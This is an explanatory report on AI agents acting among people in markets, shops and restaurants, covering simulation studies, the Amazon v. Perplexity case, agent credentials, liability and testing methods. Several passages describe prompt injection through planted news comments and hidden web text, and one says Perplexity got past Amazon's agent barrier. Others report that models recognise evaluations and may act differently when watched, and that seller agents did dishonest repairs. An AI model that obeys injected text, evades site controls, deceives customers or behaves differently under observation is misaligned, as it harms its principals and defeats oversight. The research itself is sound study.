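Warning some of the agents helps because too many take the emptier road without a warning and far too few take it with one. Without a warning, about 70% of agents that see the travel times take that road, compared with about 4% of warned agents. If 30% of agents get the warning, the total is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. A navigation service could do this, but it would have to deliberately give its customers different information. It would also have to know how each model reacts, and a mix that works for one model could cause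 a jam after an update.

Using several models also seems sensible, since different models clash less often than copies of one, but a mixed population doesn't guarantee mixed behaviour. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) show this in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, which simulates a market with 15 trading agents, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families of small open models. When a company announced layoffs in purely factual terms, the Mistral agents placed 17.5% of the orders. When the announcement came with an explanation, their share was 57.4%, although they were still a third of the agents. The change in wording drew them into trading while the others held back slightly more, a shift that a regulator could not have detected by counting the models in use.

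Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that diversity among agents can make collective outcomes worse. He had seven very small models compete for a limited resource, such as charging points for electric cars. When there was room for fewer than half of them, diverse agents that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than his simplest agents did. When there was more room, they did better than the simplest agents. He concludes that a city with seven cars and two charging points should give every car the same cheap software.

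That advice goes further than the experiment supports. Johnson's simplest agents decided by coin toss, weighted so that on average exactly as many tried to charge as there were places. The other agents didn't know how many places there were. Among agents that learned, identical ones caused the most overload when places were scarce. The result therefore supports choosing at random with the right odds more than it supports making every agent the same. A restaurant agent could similarly pick at random from the five best matches, which would give its principal a slightly worse dinner on average but a better chance of a table.

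### A market that works for people

Similar habits can also stall a market. In a double auction, buyers and sellers openly post the prices they would accept, and anyone can take the best offer on the other side. Many stock exchanges and electricity markets work this way. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith showed that small groups trading like this soon approach the price at which supply equals demand. None of the traders knows that price, and each needs to know only the most they would pay or the least they would accept. If the price is too high, some sellers find no buyer and undercut the others, and if it is too low, buyers outbid each other.

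*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* repeats Smith's experiment with agents. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers with private limits between $0.75 and $3.25. Ideally, they would make six trades at $2 in each round, for a total gain of $7.50. The table compares the first and last of five rounds. Price error is how far prices typically were from $2, as a percentage, and the last column gives the share of the $7.50 that the traders captured.

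| Traders | Price error, first to last round | Gains captured, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% to 3.5% | No figure |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 27.6% to 11.7% | 79% to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% to 28.1% | 83% to 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% to 15.6% | 47% to 67% |

Only the GPT-5.4 Mini agents steadily approached the right price, and they were still much further from it than people were. GPT-5.4 did worst in the fourth round, when its agents captured 36% of the possible gains and missed out on $4.80. They usually improved their offers by one cent at a time and refused to trade until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed, and the round often ended before that happened.

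As in Liang and Xu's negotiations, patience may help one trader but can hurt everyone when all the traders are patient. Each market contained copies of one model and no people, so the experiment doesn't show what share of agents would stall a market. The limit of 300 turns per round also penalised slow bargaining, and longer rounds might have produced more trades. The figures for people come from a single session more than 60 years ago, but later experiments with people have repeatedly reached the same result.

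*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) examines markets in which sellers know more than buyers, as in car repair. Four buyers each have a big or a small problem, and only the four sellers can tell which. An expensive repair fixes either problem, while a cheap one fixes only the small one. A dishonest seller can do the cheap repair on a big problem or charge for the expensive repair after doing the cheap one. Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 agents play both roles for 16 rounds and compared the results with those of a 2011 experiment on people.

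The buyers' agents tended to choose the same seller here too. Sellers with any customers had about three of the four buyers on average, compared with 1.5 in the human markets. Prices were lower, but the sellers' agents chose the cheap repair for almost every big problem unless they were instructed to care about the buyer. Human sellers chose the cheap repair for 73% of big problems.

A rule requiring sellers to charge for the repair they had actually done helped people but had the opposite effect on agents. In the human markets, it raised the share of possible gains that traders captured from 13% to 34%. With agents that had no special instructions, the share fell from 47% to 9%. The rule lets a careful buyer work out from the two prices which repair would earn the seller more, but the buyers' agents looked only at how low the prices were. The levels aren't directly comparable, because human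 sellers also earned something when they had no customers, but the opposite changes suggest that a consumer protection tested on people could fail once agents do the buying and selling. In a single-round version, a stricter rule that required sellers to fix the problem brought every buyer into the market.

### When similarity helps

Similar agents can also improve a market if their judgments are correct. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated trading in one asset and raised the agent share from zero to 100% by replacing traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The agents saw the price and a rough estimate of the true value. With each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the agent share rose.

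In this market, each agent buys or sells roughly in proportion to the gap between price and value. Twice as many agents therefore buy or sell twice as much at any given gap and close it in about half the time. But the test was easy because the agents had an estimate of the value and their rivals traded at random, so the result doesn't show that agents would price shares better than human investors.

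Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The error now grew with the agent share, and in a market made up entirely of agents it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured how readily agents obey text in a news feed. Someone who wanted to move a real market could post similar comments.

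The argument that stronger models may add risk concerns the part of each agent's trading that the gap between price and value doesn't explain. If these leftovers are independent, they cancel out in a large population. If they have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average across *N* agents is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

where *σ*² is the variance for a single agent. The first term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, but the second doesn't depend on *N*, so adding agents can't remove it. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 would remain in even the largest group.

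Mistakes were more correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. If that holds generally, using several providers isn't enough to protect a market, because the best models from each will make similar mistakes.

The evidence for this is still thin. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Stronger models might also have smaller leftovers, which would reduce the risk even if the correlation rose. Each simulated market used only one model, so Ross and colleagues didn't directly test whether a mixture of stronger models makes a market less stable.

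### Proportion, threshold and reversal

Some harms don't depend on the share of participants that are agents. For example, a single fast agent can take a restaurant's last table. Agents' effect on a price, however, is roughly proportional to their share, whether they move it towards the true value or away from it.

Some harms appear only past a threshold because other participants can compensate for the agents up to a point. On the two roads, people could do so until agents made up half the group. In Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market, bargain hunters could usually absorb the sales of 100 agents but rarely those of 200. The threshold depends on how much spare capacity a channel has, so no single agent share is safe everywhere. The threshold can also be well below half. In Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues' *Machine Spirits* (2026), price bubbles sometimes formed when only a minority of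 the agents were prone to them. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by Meng and Chen in which systemic risk has no sudden threshold but grows faster than the share of traders who use AI.

The effect of agents on a group can reverse as their share grows. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked groups of people and agents to describe an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired at random, wrote descriptions separately and then saw how similar the two descriptions were. The researchers scored how closely each group's final descriptions agreed. Groups with no agents scored 0.695. The score was 8% higher than that when an eighth of the members were agents, 23% lower when a third were, and 15% lower when half were. When three-quarters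 were agents, it was 0.725, about 4% higher than with no agents.

When there were only a few agents, they adopted the people's phrases and helped to spread them. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adopted the other's phrases. When agents were a large majority, people adopted the agents' phrases and the group agreed again. Groups led by people used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while those led by agents listed triangles and squares.

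The exact pattern may not replicate. Only three agents in total took part in the condition where agents made up an eighth of participants, which implies a single group of 24, so the 8% gain there could be luck. The drop at one third also disappeared when Chen and colleagues used a weaker model. But if unwritten norms form in a similar way, a few agents in a town would learn from its diners how long it is polite to hold a table, whereas a large majority of agents might teach the diners.

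## Who may admit or exclude an agent, and who answers for what it does?

A website can try to control how many agents it lets in, which is harder for a town whose diners use them. In October, eBay locked the account of Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer and the Instinct user with more than 20 sudden listings, apparently mistaking his agent for a thief. According to Gazetteer SF, he had just listed an old blazer when eBay emailed him that someone might have accessed his account without permission. eBay also removed the new listings, reset his password and suggested that he run antivirus software.

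### Why a site can't tell an assistant from a thief

A website can't detect whether a customer gave a visitor permission or what the visitor's purpose is, and these are what separate a customer's agent from a thief or a scraper. An agent using a password its customer shared logs in just as a thief with a stolen password does, and either may then do in a minute what would take the customer an evening. A scraper, a program that copies a site's pages in bulk, may not need a password, but it loads pages faster than anyone could read them, as does an agent comparing prices.

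The visitor's location is a poor guide too. An agent that runs on its maker's servers connects from an unfamiliar computer, as a thief would. Comet, the startup Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, runs on the customer's computer, so its visits look like the customer's. Browsers also send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, but any program can send any text.

A security alarm designed to catch thieves becomes less useful as more customers use agents. Suppose thieves set off a site's alarm 90 times a day and customers' own agents set it off 10 times. If the site locks the account each time, nine locks in ten stop a thief. If agents become 100 times as common and theft stays the same, agents set off the alarm 1,000 times a day, and about 92% of the locks shut out innocent customers. The site can accept those mistaken locks, let more thieves through, or find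 a better way to recognise agents.

### Keeping agents out

eBay mostly bans them. In December 2025 it added a policy on robots and agents to its site's code, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. Its user agreement already banned robots, and an update that took effect on 20 February 2026 made clear that the ban includes AI agents without eBay's permission. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* quotes the new wording, which names "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. An agent that asks its user to approve each order might seem to escape the ban, but the clause covers other "automated means" as well, so approval may not be enough.

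eBay's ban on AI shopping agents doesn't apply to agents that have eBay's permission. eMarketer's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that ChatGPT is exempt, because eBay had worked with OpenAI to test an earlier agent, Operator.

At first, Muse could still browse eBay. One user received a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices, shipping details and notes on their condition, until the agent reported in November that eBay had blocked it. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, adds that Muse sometimes sent people to other sites that mirrored eBay's listings, so eBay lost visits from potential buyers. eBay wouldn't discuss whether it had introduced new limits, but described its approach to outside agents as selective. Morton (2026), in *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver*,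 reports that the resale site Depop will add its own restrictions on 1 January 2027.

A ban is easy to write, and it spares a site from having to judge each agent. But it works best against agents that identify themselves, because the site can block those at once, while a disguised agent may get in. A ban therefore gives agent makers a reason to hide what their products are, which makes it even harder to tell a helpful agent from one used to steal.

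### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American lawsuit over agents, which Amazon filed against Perplexity in November 2025, is largely about such a disguise. Perplexity chose not to give Comet's agent a user-agent string that would show when a customer had switched it on. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

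Amazon argues that a shop may decide whom it deals with. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The company also says agents may miss the best price or delivery option and create security risks. In an earlier dispute, Perplexity bought goods through Amazon accounts it managed itself. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter that this could make it hard for customers to return the goods.

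Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to suppress a rival that undermines its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity compares its agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. Amazon answers that Safari doesn't decide what to click, whereas Perplexity's servers direct an agent that acts on its own.

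The customer can also argue that the account is hers, that she may use it whenever she likes, and that she has chosen a tool that spares her the adverts. Neither company is a neutral representative of her interests, because Amazon sells advertising and launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity has a product to sell.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. To win under the provision at issue, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. In March 2026 a trial judge found strong evidence of a violation and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order and then overturned it on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal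 appeals court to apply the hacking law to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The appeals court's reasoning in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* depended on who enters Amazon's computers. Smith (2026), writing for the three judges, began with the text of the law, which punishes a person or company that gains access. An agent is neither, so it can only be somebody's tool. Comet's agent takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer enters Amazon's computers with the agent's help and that Perplexity doesn't enter them.

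Courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, which also supported this reading. Amazon's interpretation, by contrast, might have made criminals of shoppers who had helped Perplexity get in. Smith also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

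The decision concerns only a temporary order and one type of claim, so it does not give agents a general right to shop anywhere, and the trial court still has to decide the case. The decision also depends on how Comet works. If an agent browses from its maker's own servers, those servers do communicate directly with the shop, and a court could decide that the maker has entered the shop. The judges expressly left open what would happen if Perplexity had more control over its agent.

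The court also did not require Amazon to let agents in. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon began to block Muse on 20 September, after Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

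The move from hacking law to contract law shifts risk towards the customer. People who tried to shop through Muse saw a message that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Because the customer accepted those conditions, a shop could close her account for sending an agent even if it never won a case against the agent's maker.

### Admitting the agents that identify themselves

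A site can also admit only agents that identify themselves. It could then set a limit for each agent and hold its maker to account. For this to work, agents need a reason to identify themselves, such as fewer security checks or a higher limit. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which agents qualify. Large companies can negotiate with eBay, but a student who has written her own agent probably can't. A site that sells its own assistant also has a reason to find fault with other agents.

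Another approach is to give agents a separate entrance, where they deal with the site's computers directly instead of clicking through pages made for people. Muse already reaches restaurants this way through OpenTable. The site can send the price, deposit and cancellation terms in a fixed format that an agent is less likely to misread. It can also slow agents down without slowing people down. But a small restaurant can't build such a system and would have to join a platform that has one. And if the separate entrance offers fewer tables or slower service, agents will go back to the ordinary website and pass for people. To prevent this, the site has to make the separate entrance attractive or police the ordinary website too.

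Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss both approaches in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They argue that agents need shared external systems as well as better behavior, much as online shopping needed secure connections between browsers and websites. These systems would link an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and undo harm. Their proposals include agent channels, which are separate entrances for agents, and rollbacks, which would reverse an agent's mistaken actions. A rollback would have been useful for the gym waiting list, where the agent could remove someone but couldn't put them back.

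### How an agent can prove whom it acts for

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a television for at most $600. A shop that wants to know whom it is dealing with has to check which company's software is visiting, whether the customer allowed that software to use her account, and what she agreed to pay for. Each check uses a different technique.

Signed requests identify the software using a pair of mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the secret key, but can't forge one.

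1. The agent's maker keeps the secret key and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. Each time the agent requests a page, its software signs a short record that includes the shop's address, the time and an expiry time.
3. The shop looks up the public key and checks the signature. If it matches, the request came from someone who holds the maker's secret key.

A scraper that copies an agent's user-agent string still can't produce this signature. Copying an old signed request won't help it for long either, because the signature works only for that shop and soon expires. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, sets out how to sign requests this way, and OpenAI began using it for its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

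The signature shows that the agent is OpenAI's, but millions of people may use the same product. To show that it acts for this customer, the agent needs a delegated credential. It sends her to the shop's own login page, where she enters her password and chooses what the agent may do, such as place orders but not change her address. The shop then gives the agent a token, a long code that stands for those permissions. The agent includes the token with each request and never learns the password. Many websites already connect apps this way, using a standard called OAuth.

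Because Wennerberg's agent shared his password, eBay could not shut it out without shutting him out too. A token issued to the agent by eBay might have spared him most of his trouble. If the token had allowed five listings a day, the sixth would have failed. If eBay had still been suspicious, it could have cancelled the token without touching his password or account.

A token that allows purchases doesn't show that she wants this particular television. A payment mandate is better evidence. Google and a large group of payment and technology companies introduced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, and its original version has three kinds of signed record. If she is present, the shop signs a cart with the exact goods and price, and she signs it too. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs instructions in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline.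 The third record shows the card network and her bank that an agent was involved and whether she was present.

If a dispute arises, these records show what she approved. For example, they would show that a $700 purchase broke her $600 limit. But a shop that can read the limit may refuse to accept less than $600, so a safer design would show the limit only to whoever approves the payment.

### What a valid signature leaves open

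An agent can pass all of these checks and still do something its principal doesn't want. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* reports that one agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard they already owned. A signed instruction to find a good snowboard would have covered that purchase, because a signature protects an instruction against tampering but can't supply information the principal left out.

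Signatures don't stop prompt injection either. If hidden text on a web page gets the agent to buy a worthless voucher, its request still carries a genuine signature and token. A tight mandate limits the damage, because permission to buy a television doesn't cover a voucher, but a vague one such as "buy what I need for the party" would let the purchase through.

Identifying an agent doesn't guarantee that it will behave well either. The AI Village email that infuriated Rob Pike named the model that wrote it. Chan and colleagues propose certificates in which someone vouches for how an agent behaves or what it can do. These would be more informative than a name but harder to keep accurate, since the company may change the model soon after the test.

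One principal can also hold several valid tokens. If a restaurant assigns tables by lottery and wants one entry per diner, it has to link every agent to a real person, for instance through an official digital identity. That would stop someone from entering 20 times, but it would also end anonymous browsing and create a record of everything people ask their agents to do. A site can reduce this loss of privacy by asking for proof of identity only when someone books a scarce table and letting agents read the menu without it.

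### When a machine makes the contract

Under American law, software can make a binding contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about the deal or read its terms, and a program can also form one with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

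The 1999 drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, and their official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Comet. This view helps customers gain access through an agent, because the agent's visit counts as theirs. By the same logic, the agent's purchases should count as theirs too, including mistaken ones. The court didn't go that far, and Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws.

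Companies also answer for their own machines. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but another page on the airline's website said he couldn't. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is persuasive because a company would plainly be responsible for the same error on a web page.

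Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, took the same view in its 2026 guidance on AI agents. It told businesses that they are as responsible for what an agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. A shop therefore can't avoid responsibility for a customer's complaint by blaming its software company, though it may be able to recover any compensation it pays from that company later.

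The EU disclosure duty that has applied since 2 August 2026 is narrow. It protects people who deal directly with an AI, so Strauss should have learned at once that a machine was calling. It wouldn't obviously help eBay, because an agent that fills in eBay's forms is communicating with a computer. It also requires a caller to reveal that it is an AI but not whom it represents, which matters more to a restaurant that wants to charge someone for an empty table.

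### One snowboard too many

Suppose a woman tells her agent to find a good snowboard for under $400, and it buys one online for $350 with her card. When the parcel arrives, she sees that the snowboard is identical to the one in her garage.

Under American law, she probably has a contract with the shop. She told the agent to buy, it stayed within her limit, and the shop had no way of knowing what was in her garage. The 1999 model law lets a person cancel some mistaken orders, such as 11 snowboards instead of one, if the shop's system gave her no chance to correct the error and she reports it promptly. But that rule covers a person's own mistake in dealing with someone else's machine, and here her agent made the mistake while the shop's system worked properly.

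Her bank probably won't have to refund her either. Federal law caps a cardholder's loss at $50 when someone uses her credit card without authority, but she gave the agent the card and asked it to shop. In practice, she depends on the shop's returns policy. If the shop takes the snowboard back, she may lose only the postage, say $30. If all sales are final, she loses $350 minus whatever she can get by selling the board.

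In the European Union and Britain, a consumer who buys goods online from a business can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though she may have to pay for the return. The right doesn't depend on who made the mistake, so it applies when an agent did, even though lawmakers didn't have agents in mind. It doesn't cover a purchase from a private seller on eBay or a restaurant booking for a particular evening.

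Small changes to the story move the loss to someone else, as the table shows for American law.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent bought a board she already owned | The customer, unless the shop accepts returns |
| She approved the exact board on screen before the agent paid | The customer, with even less room to object |
| The shop's chatbot told her agent, wrongly, that the board was a different model | The shop, by the reasoning in *Moffatt* |
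| The agent paid $500, and the shop had seen her signed limit of $400 | The shop has a weak claim to the money, though card network rules may decide who pays first |
| A thief used her stolen card details | The bank or the shop, apart from at most $50 |
| Hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into buying the board | Unclear, because she authorised the agent but not the purchase |

With an approval step, a customer who reads the screen will notice the duplicate and save $350, but if she taps "approve" without looking, she gives the shop better evidence against her.

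The table omits the agent's maker, which may be the only party that could have prevented the mistake, for instance by having the agent check her past orders. She could claim that the maker was careless or misled her about what the agent could do, but its terms of service may limit what she can recover. Users have sued over such promises, as in a class action filed in November 2026 over whether a setting in Comet really controls the browser's access to their browsing history (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they would not cover her purchase of an unwanted snowboard.

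This gives the maker too little reason to fix small errors. If an agent costs each of 100,000 customers $30 in return postage, they lose $3 million, but suing for $30 isn't worthwhile for any of them. A maker could promise to refund such losses, which would give it a direct reason to improve the agent. It would then have to charge more for the service and deal with customers who change their minds and then call the purchase a mistake. Signed instructions would help it reject some of those claims, such as one from a customer who had asked for the exact snowboard the agent bought, but not one from a customer who had asked only for a good snowboard.

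## How can these failures be tested?

A restaurant considering a lottery for its tables, or a court considering a fee, would like to know how people and agents will respond before adopting it. Few such remedies have been tested with both in the same trial. Researchers can run several kinds of test, and their choice limits what they can learn.

### Five kinds of test

The cheapest test is to run agents in a simulation without people. Researchers can repeat it thousands of times, change one detail at a time and cause crashes without hurting anyone. In one such simulation, Magentic Marketplace, customers' agents tended to take the first offer, but the simulation can't show how a restaurant owner would respond to losing customers this way. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) advises using negotiations between agents to learn about negotiations between people, but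 not as a substitute for them. Researchers can run many negotiations between agents to explore the possibilities, then fewer with people to correct the results.

Researchers can also run a classic human experiment on agents and compare the results with those from human participants. Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, did this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with a recipient who has no say. The most sophisticated OpenAI model in the study was the most generous, though it shared less with a charity or the human experimenter than with other AI agents. This method shows how agents and people differ under the same rules. But a model's training data may include descriptions of a famous game, and the results don't reflect how other people react.

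Researchers can test for these failures by putting people and agents together in laboratory groups, like the ones that chose between two roads. They assign groups to conditions at random, so they can identify causes and effects, including how people adapt. The stakes are small, though, and a session rarely lasts more than two hours, so habits that take a month to form won't appear.

Participants have more at stake in pilots that use real goods or services. The sellers in Project Deal were parting with their own bicycles, but Anthropic ran only four copies of the market, all among its own staff.

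Monitoring after release covers the most people and may be the only way to catch rare accidents, but it often lacks a comparison group. The flooding dataset shows that officials blamed AI for surges in requests, but nobody knows how many requests would have come without it. A staggered launch can help by providing a comparison. Muse reached Britain on 24 November, so researchers could compare the change in British restaurants' no-shows after that date with the change in a similar country that didn't have Muse. Without the second country, they might attribute a change caused by Christmas to agents.

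| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone in a simulation | How agents affect each other, over thousands of runs | How people respond |
| Agents in a classic human experiment | How agents differ from people under the same rules | What happens when the two meet |
| Laboratory groups of people and agents | What causes what when they meet | Slow changes, or behaviour when a lot is at stake |
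| Pilots with real goods or services | Behaviour when people care about the result | Whether the result would repeat elsewhere |
| Monitoring after release | Scale, rare accidents and long-term adaptation | What would have happened without agents |

### Separate groups don't test a mixed one

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared how people and agents bargain among themselves. In the study, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Groups of three agents then traded with the same starting chips and the same private values. No group mixed people and agents, so the study did not test how people deal with agents, though it is easy to mistake for such a test.

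In the version with three chip colours, people captured 59% of the largest possible surplus and agents based on GPT-4o captured 62%, but they traded differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often refused. The agents tended to offer more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other agents usually accepted.

The study covers only groups of three people and groups of three agents, so it doesn't show what would happen in mixed groups, such as one person negotiating with two agents. The person might keep proposing even swaps, or might discover how much the agents give away and demand five chips for one. The researchers write that it is unclear whether people's fairness would last against negotiators who may not share it.

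Averaging the results from all-human and all-agent groups doesn't work as an estimate for mixed groups either. In the two-road experiment, trips in groups of ten people and ten agents averaged 62 minutes, well below the midpoint of about 78 minutes between the all-human and all-agent averages, because the people adapted to the agents.

Separate groups are still useful for providing a baseline and showing which habits a person might exploit, but they can't show whether anyone does exploit them.

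### Simulated users are too easy to work with

Recruiting people is slow, so many tests use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human. Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with real people. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent working in customer service has to change orders or bookings without breaking company policy.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. The simulators were more patient and more alike than the people, and they complained less when something went wrong. They also tended to volunteer details, such as an order number, that real customers leave out until asked. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of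 its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% for people.

In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues prompted a simulator to behave more the way real people had. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Real people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with each other.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the simulator could move an agent's success rate by 9 percentage points. It also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks of varying difficulty. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers had been 60%.

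Part of the first gap is probably an artefact, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by the results of only five simulated runs each. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. Chance doesn't easily explain the second gap. The agent succeeded on 68% of all the benchmark's shopping tasks with that simulator, so chance should have made the 60% tasks look slightly harder than they were. But each level contained only three tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable.

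The people in these studies were also playing a role. None of them risked missing a real flight, so real customers might be even less patient.

This matters more for mixed populations than for ordinary customer service, because the tests are often about people's impatience and variety. A simulated restaurant manager who never loses her temper can't show whether an agent's twentieth email wears people down. A simulated crowd can also misrepresent how a whole group behaves. For example, a simulation that used 20 copies of GPT-5.4 Mini as commuters would have predicted a jam that people avoided.

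Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking of the agents changes. Automatic scores also need checking. In their study, people rated as successful 71% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures, and they rated a third of its successes as failures or only partly successful.

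### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that notices it is being tested may behave differently than it would when handling a real booking. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

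This measures whether models can recognise a test when researchers ask them directly, but an agent booking a table may never consider the question. Evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of a test changed how safely it behaved, and another in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had small effects at most. Reading an agent's reasoning can miss this recognition, because a model can distinguish tests from real use without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes six models in which researchers could detect the distinction from internal activity.

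According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside organisation declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Tests may underestimate or overestimate how often agents misbehave. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. An agent that mistakes a gym's website for a practice copy might remove a stranger from the waiting list more readily than if it believed the site was real. Researchers can reduce the problem by copying real websites and requests, and can check the results against monitoring data. If agents hold extra tables in 5% of test bookings and 20% of real ones, the test underestimates how often they do it.

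### Volunteers and the public

People who join experiments differ from the people agents will meet. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Success rates with young people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria differed so little that the differences could be chance. Testing the agent with only one dialect group would have given a misleading picture of how well it worked for the other.

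People who struggle with web forms or prefer to phone are less likely to sign up for an experiment on a website, yet they may have the most to gain or lose from agents. A study of a benefits office should therefore recruit some participants at the office, even though that takes longer.

### Results about replaced models

By the time a study appears, its models are often old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), an analysis of 1,845 publications that compared language models, found that the median age of the models at publication rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 days in 2026. The chip-trading study, published in March 2026, used two models from May 2024. It also tried two newer models, but they couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

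Stronger methods can lengthen the delay. In medicine, randomised trials were on average 2.8 model generations behind, compared with 1.7 for preprints, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). Experiments with both people and agents may have the same problem, since they also take time to organise.

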